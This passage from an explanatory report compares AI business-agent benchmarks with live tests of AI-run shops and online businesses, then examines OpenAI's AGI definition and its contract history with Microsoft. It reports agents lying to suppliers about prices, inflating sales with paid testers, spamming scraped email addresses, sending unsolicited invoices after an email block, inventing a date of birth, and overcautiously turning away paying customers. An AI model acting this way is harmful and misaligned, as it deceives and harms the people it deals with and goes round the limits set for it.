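units, where c is the capacity that the designers chose. If c is 20, a product with a demand of 20 units sells 10, and one with a demand of 200 sells about 18. Sales can never reach 20 however well the agent markets the product. Fan and colleagues give an example in which two limits of this kind, one for the type of product and one for the shop, cut demand from 128 units to 9. A larger capacity would have raised every competent agent's multiple without any improvement in the agents.

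The strength of competitors has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on versions of CEO-Bench that differed only in the competitor. A weaker competitor generally made the task easier, and removing the competitor made it much easier. In YC-Bench, the designers chose the share of dishonest clients, the pay for each contract and the penalty for missing a deadline. YC-Bench states that they picked settings that were "adequately difficult without being unfair" to leading models.

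The scoring rules differ too. Unsold stock is worth nothing at the end of Vending-Bench 2, but Business Arena counts it at 85% of its value. An agent that bought too much in the last week would lose all the money it spent on the excess stock in Vending-Bench 2, but only a small part of it in Business Arena.

Results for the same model in different simulators show how large these effects are. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with 16 times its starting capital in Vending-Bench 2, 6.4 times in YC-Bench and 2.6 times in E-Commerce Bench. The ranking of models also changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was first of 15 in Business Arena but tenth of 12 in YC-Bench and 14th of 18 in E-Commerce Bench. Some of this variation may be due to the software that connects a model to its tools. When Chen and colleagues replaced their own simple version of that software with the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, the same models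 took fewer actions per day and earned less.

A better measure is how much of the available profit an agent captured, but the figure depends on what the researchers compare it with. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 43% of the best designed strategy in Business Arena. Claude Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench reached 80% of the simple program's result, but less than 1% of the $2.2 billion that Chen and colleagues loosely estimate as the most anyone could make. Comparisons between agents in the same simulator are much more reliable, because every agent has the same starting capital, rules and customers.

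### What simulation gains and what it leaves out

The main advantage of a simulator is that researchers can repeat a run. If GPT-5.6 Sol had managed one real software company, observers would have seen either an $11 million success or a bankruptcy, and either could easily have misled them. Repetition also shows how many runs a fair comparison needs. Pan and colleagues split their ten runs per model into two sets of five and found the same leading group in 98.7% of cases.

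Researchers can also change one decision and keep everything else the same, which is impossible in a real market. Pan and colleagues used this to check whether Business Arena rewards good business practice. Choosing products based on evidence of demand earned $63,600 more than the better of two careless strategies, which were buying in bulk blindly and buying only the cheapest goods. Setting prices to cover all costs, including shipping and tariffs, earned $50,300 more than charging a very high markup. Answering customers' questions carefully added only $5,600. These results make it less likely that agents earned their scores by exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

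Vending-Bench 2 is more open to that suspicion, because language models play its suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol all lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that nobody had charged it for. GPT-6 Astra never lied and still earned more than any of them, so a high score did not require dishonesty.

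Human suppliers sometimes believe false quotes too, but they can ask for proof and may refuse to deal with a customer who has cheated them. Chen and colleagues warn that a supplier played by a language model may reward promises that no real business would accept. Fan and colleagues add that an eloquent agent could talk such a supplier into selling below its own minimum price. In E-Commerce Bench, they therefore use fixed rules to decide every price and refusal, and a language model only writes the supplier's messages. An agent can still get a better price by bargaining well, but not by telling a more convincing story.

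Fixed rules also limit what a simulator can test. Its customers want only what the designers thought of, so it can show that an agent is good at running a shop but not that it could have come up with the idea for one. Many real businesses succeed because someone notices a need that others have missed, such as same-day printing of funeral programmes. An agent with an idea like that would earn nothing from it in E-Commerce Bench, where it can sell only the 6,886 products in the catalogue.

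Simulated agents also work with tools that researchers have built for them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that Business Arena tests an agent's decisions, not whether it can update a real website or handle customers through a real inbox. Simulated agents don't have to persuade a stranger to visit a new shop and trust it with a credit card, either. Agents did have to do that in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the live test of December 2026, and Faisal reported that newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lost money in all 15 businesses.

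## Real businesses: what happened when agents were given money

A live business test gives an agent real money and lets it sell to real customers. The best agents multiplied their money many times in simulated markets, but they lost money in most of the live tests of 2025 and 2026. The exception was a group of office vending machines. Their customers were mostly staff of the agent's own developer, and a person checked every purchase.

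### An office shop that began to make money

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment, Project Vend, lasted about a month, according to The Decoder. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, the company's messaging system. Under its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

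The customers and their money were real, but Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent. Its employees also came to the office to restock the fridge.

The shop lost money, largely because of its prices. Anthropic reported that one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had it for free. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others asked for them too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large order of metal cubes, which the agent then sold at a loss.

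The agent also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, it announced it would abolish discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Anthropic blamed many of these mistakes on poor tools and instructions. It also suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to say yes. In the second phase, described in its December report *Project Vend* (2025), the company tried to fix these problems. It switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect a customer's money before ordering. Anthropic also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

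Prices rose, waits became longer, and loss-making weeks became rare. The business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions in the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed, though Anthropic rated the compulsory checks among the most effective changes.

A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It cut the number of discounts by about 80%, but tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. It had many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses because it ran on the same model. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649 towards a quarterly target of $15,000.

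This is the nearest any of these live tests came to a lasting profit, but people did much of the work. Anthropic gave the agent no means of paying, so that it would have to go through a human to buy anything. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agent out of awkward deals. In one case, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. In *Safety Report August 2025*, Andon Labs describes seven office machines whose agents could pay it to help with ordering and restocking.

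The customers were also unusual, because they worked a few steps from the fridge and were curious about the agent, so it had no need to advertise. But they kept trying to trick it, and Anthropic acknowledged that business improved partly because they had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the agent in their newsroom. They talked it into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An agent that profits only when customers have stopped trying to cheat it would struggle on a website open to anyone.

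### A café and a shop with human staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, manages the business, while human baristas make the coffee and serve the customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Mona advertised the jobs, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers.

Mona was much worse at buying supplies. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. Futurism mentions that it also ordered thousands of rubber gloves. The baristas put the strangest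 purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame". Mistakes like these are nearly impossible in Vending-Bench 2, where the stock only has to fit in a machine.

By mid-May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. Some of the budget must have gone on one-time purchases, so the first month's results are weak evidence of whether the business could survive.

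The autumn figures are more informative, because early customers may have come for the novelty or the press coverage. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Sales had averaged about $190 a day in the first month. If a typical customer now spends $8, ten sales bring in $80, which would not pay one barista for a full day.

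Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, is closer to Suleyman's test because its agent, Luna, started with $100,000. Luna runs on Claude and opened the shop in April 2026 with a corporate credit card and internet access, after the founders had signed a three-year lease. By September the balance had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of the model, according to a reporter for the local news site SFGate quoted by Slashdot.

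The $40,000 fall in the balance probably leaves out some of the shop's real costs. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 for five months. Two full-time clerks would cost about the same at the city's minimum wage, and the shop also had to buy its stock. Sales were far too low to make up the difference between these costs and the fall in the balance. Fortune reported that Andon Labs formally employs the clerks and guarantees their pay.

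It is unclear how much of the managing Luna does. It deals with suppliers and tracks deliveries, while the clerks handle the physical work. One clerk, Felix Carson, told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored an instruction to check the back room because he did not want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly asked him to pick up a loose coaster that was actually an electrical cover in the floor. Carson nevertheless called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy and had to be reminded of it first.

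The shop's weak sales have several possible causes. The street is good for passing trade, but the SFGate reporter saw no other customers on arrival on a sunny weekday afternoon. The reporter found board games, paperbacks, soap dispensers and few snacks, which suggests Luna chose the wrong stock. The reporter also had to order a drink from Luna by telephone, although a clerk was standing at the counter, and Luna misheard the brand name Olipop as "lollipop". An ordinary shop would not make customers do this. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except marketing for Andon Labs. If publicity is part of the aim, the founders have reason to keep the shop open even when an ordinary owner would close it.

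### Seven agents, 2,797 emails and no revenue

Cafés and shops have fixed costs that an online business can avoid. Bottleneck Labs, another group that experiments with AI-run businesses, gave agents a computer and a bank account and let them trade online. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the group's first test, a 24-hour trial in which GPT-5.6 Sol took over GutCheck, an existing iPhone app. The model had $350 and was told to grow the business as much as possible.

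The agent improved the app's code competently but could not find a way to advertise. Bot-detection software kept it off sites such as Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying advertisements from Apple and Meta. The bank's system for issuing cards was broken, and Bottleneck Labs admitted that it had not tested the system properly. Later the computer ran out of memory and froze for three hours without the agent identifying the cause. One of the agent's few marketing successes was persuading a stranger, the founder of a patient support group, to post about the app on the group's forum without payment.

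As the deadline approached, the agent cut the price repeatedly and finally made the app free. It also paid $99.50 for 50 testers and offered them an incentive to buy the app, which would have inflated its sales figures with its own money. The business ended with $250.50, five more users and no revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, far more than the fall in the agent's balance. The cost of running the model probably accounts for most of the difference.

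In the second test, seven models each got $300, a Mac mini, 72 hours and the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the agents' combined money fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20. They earned nothing from customers, and the only payment they received was $5 that xAI's Grok 4.5 sent itself. Running the models cost about $2,800, more than their combined starting capital. Almost every agent was idle by choice for most of the test, and Meta's Muse once paused for more than 40 hours.

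The agents failed mainly at finding customers, a job that the simulators largely do for them. Their seven businesses attracted 11 genuine visitors in total. Most visitors to any website leave without buying, so even a good shop would probably sell nothing to so few people. The results therefore don't show that nobody wanted what the agents were selling.

Some of the agents' attempts to find customers harmed people. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers on the forum Hacker News and sent them repeated offers to rewrite their CVs. One recipient started a public thread to ask who else was getting the messages. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check software projects for faults. When its email provider blocked it, the agent sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work nobody had ordered. It had considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate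 way to sell. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices.

These invoices show why the word "legally" in Suleyman's 2026 wording matters. If the recipients had paid a quarter of the total, Qwen would have passed $3,000, ten times its stake, in three days, and its bank statement would have looked like that of a successful business. But demanding payment for unordered work can amount to fraud, and many countries restrict unsolicited marketing by email.

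### Make Me a Million-Bench

The most careful of the live tests is Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), which Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses from their own ideas, with $1,000 for each business. The test began on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. Faisal reported that each business had an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and an email account. An agent could also start other agents to share the work. The businesses ran on Pion, a platform Andon Labs built for its own AI-run businesses and opened to a waiting list of outside users in September.

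Four rules limited what the businesses could do. They could not contact strangers who had not contacted them first, which ruled out the methods that Grok and Qwen had used for Bottleneck Labs. They had to make refunds easy. They had to deliver within 24 hours, which excluded most goods that a factory has to make. And they could not sell anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot, which excluded some of the most obvious products for a language model, such as cover letters and birthday poems.

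Human help is the least clear part of the design. Faisal says the rules allowed none, but Astra asked for it 21 times, and Neon completed tasks that the other two models passed to a person. Some of these tasks probably involved signing up for services. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth, but Neon invented one twice.

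All 15 businesses lost money. In the table below, spending is the sum of a model's revenue and its losses.

| Model | Sales | Total revenue | Average spending per business | Revenue per dollar spent | Average loss | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $0 | $89 | 0.91 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $0.41 | $203 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $0.09 | $256 | 0.74 |

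Fable was the only model that sold with any regularity, and four of its five businesses found at least one customer. Most of the money came from two of them. Same Day Funeral Programs, which printed orders of service at short notice, took $338 from two orders. Rescheck Desk took $316 from four orders for the energy reports that American builders need to get a permit. Both products suit a seller without a reputation, because the customer has an urgent and specific need and will probably search for it online.

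The funeral business had the highest sales of the 15 businesses but also the largest loss, $503, according to figures from Andon Labs. It must have spent about $840 to win two orders worth $169 each. Rescheck Desk lost only $134 on spending of about $450, so it recovered 70 cents of every dollar it spent. Two more orders at the same price would have given it a small profit before computing costs, if they had cost nothing extra to win or fulfil. With slightly better luck over a few days, it could have been reported as a profitable AI business.

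All 12 sales in the test came through Google Ads, where a business pays each time someone clicks on its advertisement. Faisal reported that 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At a rate of 1.7%, Fable's 11 sales required about 650 clicks. Counting all their costs, its five businesses spent about $2.60 per click and took in about $1.10.

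If 4% of those visitors had bought something, matching the human rate, the five businesses together would have earned about $2.50 a click and almost broken even with these products and advertising prices. The comparison also puts Fable at a disadvantage, because its websites were at most three days old and had no reviews or returning customers, while the typical rate presumably includes many established businesses.

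### Why the model that did least came first

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit. If every dollar a business spends brings in v dollars of revenue, its profit is

(v − 1) × spending

When v is below 1, each extra dollar of spending makes the loss larger, so the best plan is to spend nothing. A program that did nothing for the 77 hours would have made zero profit, a better result than any of the three models achieved. Fable lost 59 cents on each dollar it spent and Astra lost the whole dollar, but Fable's total loss was larger because it spent almost four times as much. Astra spent $65 per business on advertising.

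Astra's caution was partly deliberate. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs said the model had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, but that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. Astra also interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away people who were ready to pay. Its forecast was accurate for the three days of the test, but a model that never tries to sell gets little evidence of whether its forecast is right.

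The test's short length makes this problem worse. When a person starts a business, the first advertisements usually lose money, but they show which product people want and what they will pay. The owner can then drop the failures and put the remaining money into the best idea. In Fable's test, Rescheck Desk recovered far more of its costs than the other businesses, but the test ended before the model could make much use of that information. An agent can't reach any multiple above 1 by keeping its money in the bank, but over six months it may do very well if it spends a fifth of its capital on finding a good product.

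The models could also have ranked differently. Fable's five businesses lost $566 more in total than Astra's, so four more orders for funeral programmes, at no extra cost, would have put Fable first. With only 12 sales in the test, the ranking is weak evidence about which model is better at business. There is stronger evidence that Fable was better at selling, since it made 11 of the 12 sales, though part of that advantage came from spending more on advertising.

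### How far the agents were from a tenfold return

By early December 2026, the best agents in these tests were close to breaking even in a small online business, not counting computing costs, but far short of Suleyman's target. Every live test with published starting and final balances ended with less money than it began with.

| Live test | Start | End | Time | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm café | $21,000 | under $5,000 | 1 month | under 0.24 |
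| San Francisco shop | $100,000 | $60,000 | 5 months | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with an app | $350 | $250.50 | 24 hours | 0.72 |
| Seven agents online | $2,100 | $1,740.20 | 72 hours | 0.83 |
| MMM-Bench, all 15 businesses | $15,000 | $12,258 | 77 hours | 0.82 |

The café and the shop look worst partly because they ran for longer and had premises and staff to pay for. They may also own equipment and stock that these balances don't include.

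In one respect the gap is smaller than it appears in the table, because a business that sells online services has a very short sales cycle. Twenty-six weeks contain about 57 periods of 77 hours. An agent that reinvested everything and made a net return of just over 4% in each period would finish with ten times its stake (1.041^57 ≈ 10). It would need to bring in about $1.04 in sales for every dollar it spent, including computing. Fable brought in 41 cents, and its best business brought in 70 cents. A model that doubled or tripled Fable's sales for the same spending would therefore be in the right range, and results in simulated businesses have improved by larger factors within a year or two.

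Growth is harder, because to turn $100,000 into $1 million in this way, an agent would have to bring in about $1 million in the last 77 hours alone. At Fable's average of $63 per order, that would take almost 16,000 orders, and its five businesses together received 11. Few people need a funeral programme on any given day, and buying more clicks for the same product usually costs more per click. The agent would have to keep finding new products or choose one with a very large market, where it would face established sellers. On MMM-Bench's $1,000 stake, the same multiple would take only about 160 orders in the last period, so an agent could achieve a tenfold return on a small stake long before it could pass Suleyman's test.

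Computing costs add to the current losses. Andon Labs did not publish the computing cost for MMM-Bench, but Bottleneck Labs' seven agents each used about $400 of computing in a test of nearly the same length. A similar bill would have roughly tripled the average MMM-Bench loss, from $183 to $583. It would matter much less to a business with $100,000, unless running a larger company took far more computing. The price of a given level of AI ability also tends to fall.

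Project Vend remains the best evidence that an agent can make a legal profit, but it is not strong evidence that one could pass Suleyman's test. Its revenue was in the thousands of dollars, and people approved the purchases, moved the goods and stopped at least one illegal deal. Most of its sales were to the developer's own staff, and the independent rules proposed earlier for the test would exclude those sales.

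None of these tests had a human control group, so they do not show whether the agents did worse than people would have. Most founders with $1,000 and 77 hours would probably lose money too, especially if they had to deliver within a day and could not call anyone they knew. Andon Labs could find out by giving 15 people the same stake, tools, rules and deadline. If they also lost about $180 on average, that would suggest the agents lost money mainly because starting a business in three days is hard, rather than because of the limits of AI. If several made a profit, their websites and advertisements would show what the agents had missed.

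## OpenAI's definition: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and gives the company the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. This definition is broader than Suleyman's test, which requires one kind of work, running a profitable shop.

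The definition had a practical use from the beginning. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Estimating that chance requires knowing what counts as AGI, and the charter's only guidance on this is its eleven-word definition.

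### What the terms could mean

"Highly autonomous" could mean that a system can finish a task once a person has assigned it. It could also mean that the system can do a whole job without anyone assigning tasks or checking results. Suppose an accountant gives an AI a stack of client files each morning, and each evening she reads and signs the tax returns it has prepared. The AI is highly autonomous in the first sense but not the second.

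Most employees would also fail under the stricter meaning, because a manager assigns and checks their work. It seems fairer to ask whether the system needs more supervision than a person in the same job. The agent in Anthropic's office shop did, since a person had to check every purchase, and few human shopkeepers need that.

"Outperform" could refer to quality or to value for money. Suppose a professional translator charges a manufacturer $600 to translate a washing machine manual and makes two small mistakes, while an AI charges $2 and makes five. The translator's work is better, but many manufacturers would choose the AI.

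An AI can also outperform people at a task but cost far more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. But a run at the same setting cost $17,332, enough to pay people for more than 900 attempts, even with the bonus they got for finishing a game.

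OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform. An AI that writes better wills than the average solicitor may still write worse ones than a specialist in complicated estates. A solicitor who uses the AI may also do better than the AI working alone.

"Most" normally means more than half, but OpenAI does not specify what to count, such as tasks or jobs. Suppose an AI could do 60% of the tasks in every job better than humans, and none of the rest. In a hospital, it could write a nurse's notes and plan the shifts but could not turn a patient over in bed. It would outperform humans at most tasks but could not do any job from start to finish.

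"Economically valuable" work could mean only paid work, or any work that would be worth paying for. A man who looks after his elderly father at home does the same work as a paid carer, but under the first reading it doesn't count unless he hires someone else to do it. Leaving out unpaid care makes the definition easier for an AI without a body to meet, since much of that care is lifting, washing and feeding people.

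The same phrase leaves open whether physical work counts. Many definitions of AGI, including METR's, refer only to cognitive tasks, and some people read the charter that way too. But the charter's wording doesn't exclude physical work, and people pay for roofing and cleaning. If only cognitive work counted, an AI that was better than people at everything done on a computer but unable to lift a box would pass easily. If physical work counts too, whether that AI passes depends on how much of the economy is desk work and how that share is measured.

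### A toy economy

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 do manual work for $40,000 a year each and 40 do desk work for $100,000 each. An AI company then releases a system that is better than people at all the desk work but can do none of the manual work.

| Measure | Manual work | Desk work | Desk work's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Wages | $2.4 million | $4 million | 62.5% |
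| Wages, plus 50 unpaid carers valued at the manual wage | $4.4 million | $4 million | 48% |
| Total pay after desk work becomes 90% cheaper | $2.4 million | $0.4 million | 14% |

The system fails if "most" refers to workers, because it can replace only 40 of the 100. It passes if "most" refers to wages, because those 40 workers earn 62.5% of the total. Counting unpaid care as well makes it fail again.

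The last row shows what could happen once customers start to use the system. If it does desk work for a tenth of the old price, and people buy the same amount as before, spending on desk work falls from $4 million to $400,000, which is about 14% of all spending on work. The system then fails the test it passed at the old prices, even though it has not become worse at anything.

A much smaller price cut would have the same effect. If the price of desk work falls to a fraction p of its old level, its share of total pay is

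4p / (2.4 + 4p)

This is exactly half when p is 0.6, so any price cut of more than 40% turns a pass into a fail.

People usually buy more of something when it becomes cheaper. After a 90% price cut, they would have to buy more than six times as much desk work for it to remain above half of total pay. Demand for software or legal advice could conceivably grow that much, but demand for tax returns would not, because people usually need only one a year. A commercially successful AI could therefore make the definition harder to meet by lowering the price of the work it does best.

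One solution is to use wages from a fixed year before AI began to compete with people, much as statisticians measure economic growth at the prices of a base year. For the charter, 2018 would be a natural choice. But kinds of work invented after 2018 would then have no value in the measure, which would become less relevant every year.

### How the definition entered a contract

These ambiguities became important once a large amount of money depended on them. In July 2019, Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money for computing. Over the next seven years, the partners changed AGI's role in their agreement three times.

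| Date | Condition for AGI | Who decided | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition | OpenAI's board | Its rights to any AGI system |
| 2023 | The ability to generate roughly $100 billion in profits, according to press reports | OpenAI | Its rights to any AGI system |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and experts verify it | OpenAI and an independent panel | Exclusive rights, a share of revenue and access to research methods |
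| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter's wording is almost the same, but it refers to "systems". A hundred specialised programs, each better than people at a few jobs, might therefore together count as AGI under the charter, while the contract would require a single system to do all of that work.

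The contract's test for AGI was the range of work an AI could do, as judged by OpenAI's board. Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the board would determine when the company had reached AGI and that Microsoft's licences covered only earlier technology. The board could therefore deny Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest partner, access to OpenAI's best product. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, described such a decision as the only risk to Microsoft's access, which otherwise ran through 2030.

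Some Microsoft executives had always considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to *Wall Street Journal* sources cited by Futurism. Microsoft accepted it because the company was far behind on AI in 2019. The same sources said OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI when they released a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent seems unlikely to satisfy the definition, because programming is only one occupation. The executives would have had to argue that an AI that can write any program can also do most other work, which its coding results would not show.

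### The $100 billion criterion

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft added a financial condition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

Accounts differ on how this condition related to the old definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an added requirement, so a system would have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also produce the returns. Futurism describes a separate category, "sufficient AGI", which depended only on profits of roughly $92 billion.

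The $92 billion figure came from an investment deal. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which California Insider described in its coverage of the Musk trial, gave $92 billion as the target return on Microsoft's $13 billion investment. From 2025 the target would grow by 20% a year, on top of adjustments for inflation, until OpenAI met it. If the AGI threshold followed that target, it would have passed $130 billion after two increases and $190 billion after four, and an AI whose abilities stayed the same would have fallen further short of it each year.

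The financial condition used a forecast of OpenAI's profits instead of the range of an AI's abilities, and profits also depend on prices, costs and competitors. A company could in principle earn $100 billion from one very popular product that did a single job, or earn nothing from an AI that outperformed humans at nearly everything because it gave the AI away.

The phrase "ability to generate" made the condition harder to check, because OpenAI did not need to have earned the money already. Someone would have had to judge whether its systems could earn it in future. When The Information revealed the figure in December 2024, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder.

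### An expert panel, then no test at all

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced the change but did not name the panel's members or say what standard they would apply. The panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI's board decide alone, since the company would benefit from a declaration, but the experts would still have had to decide what "most" and "outperform" meant.

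The agreement also made a declaration of AGI less important, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI. Verification of AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise end in 2030.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. Two months later, they removed the link between AGI and their payments. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement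 does not mention AGI. Willison and the news site The Verge took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead.

The charter's definition also lost some of its prominence. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), released one day before the new agreement, sets out five principles for the company: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but the document uses the term "AGI" only twice and never defines it. Altman wrote that users should be able to accomplish increasingly valuable tasks with OpenAI's products. Unlike the charter's definition, this standard measures what people can do with AI, not whether AI outperforms them.

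Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noted that OpenAI's new principles do not repeat the charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it continues. Unlike the charter's promise, which depended on how close a rival was to AGI, the new commitment depends on how serious the problems are, which people can discuss without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

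### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the exchange from The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

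Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that Brockman left readers to decide for themselves whether AGI had arrived and added, "I think we're there." A year earlier, the same remark could have started a dispute over billions of dollars, but now Brockman could present it as a personal opinion. The article gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI has also used the charter's definition, and the two can give different answers. For example, an AI could be a better mathematician than any human and still be unable to do most paid jobs.

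Altman has been much less enthusiastic about the term. In the summer of 2025, he called AGI "not a super-useful term" (Fortune, 2025). On a podcast shortly before the Astra launch, he called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" (Information Age). He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring its arrival would have no significance. Yet at a preview for important customers, he predicted that Astra would be the first model to invent new things that matter, and called this "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, 2026).

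Invention is a different criterion from the charter's. Most paid work involves no inventing, so an AI could outperform humans at most of it without having an original idea. An AI could also make an important discovery in chemistry but be unable to do routine work such as payroll.

### Objections from outside OpenAI

Rebecca Johnson, a researcher on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the charter's definition contains a value judgement. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, and the definition gives less weight to things like care and ethical judgement. She also asked why economic value should be the threshold for general intelligence.

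The toy economy supports her point about wages. If a new law doubled the manual wage to $80,000, desk work's share of total wages would fall from 62.5% to about 45%, and the same AI would no longer qualify as AGI. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the definition to describe a property of the AI. The definition can still be useful for estimating how much of the economy AI could affect, since wages are relevant to that.

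Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubted that Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that researchers could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, but the charter's definition covers only "most" economically valuable work, so an AI could meet it while failing at trivial tasks with little economic value. Walsh's objection is stronger against definitions that require full human breadth, such as ARC Prize's, under which a system must be able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress but did not claim that the model was AGI.

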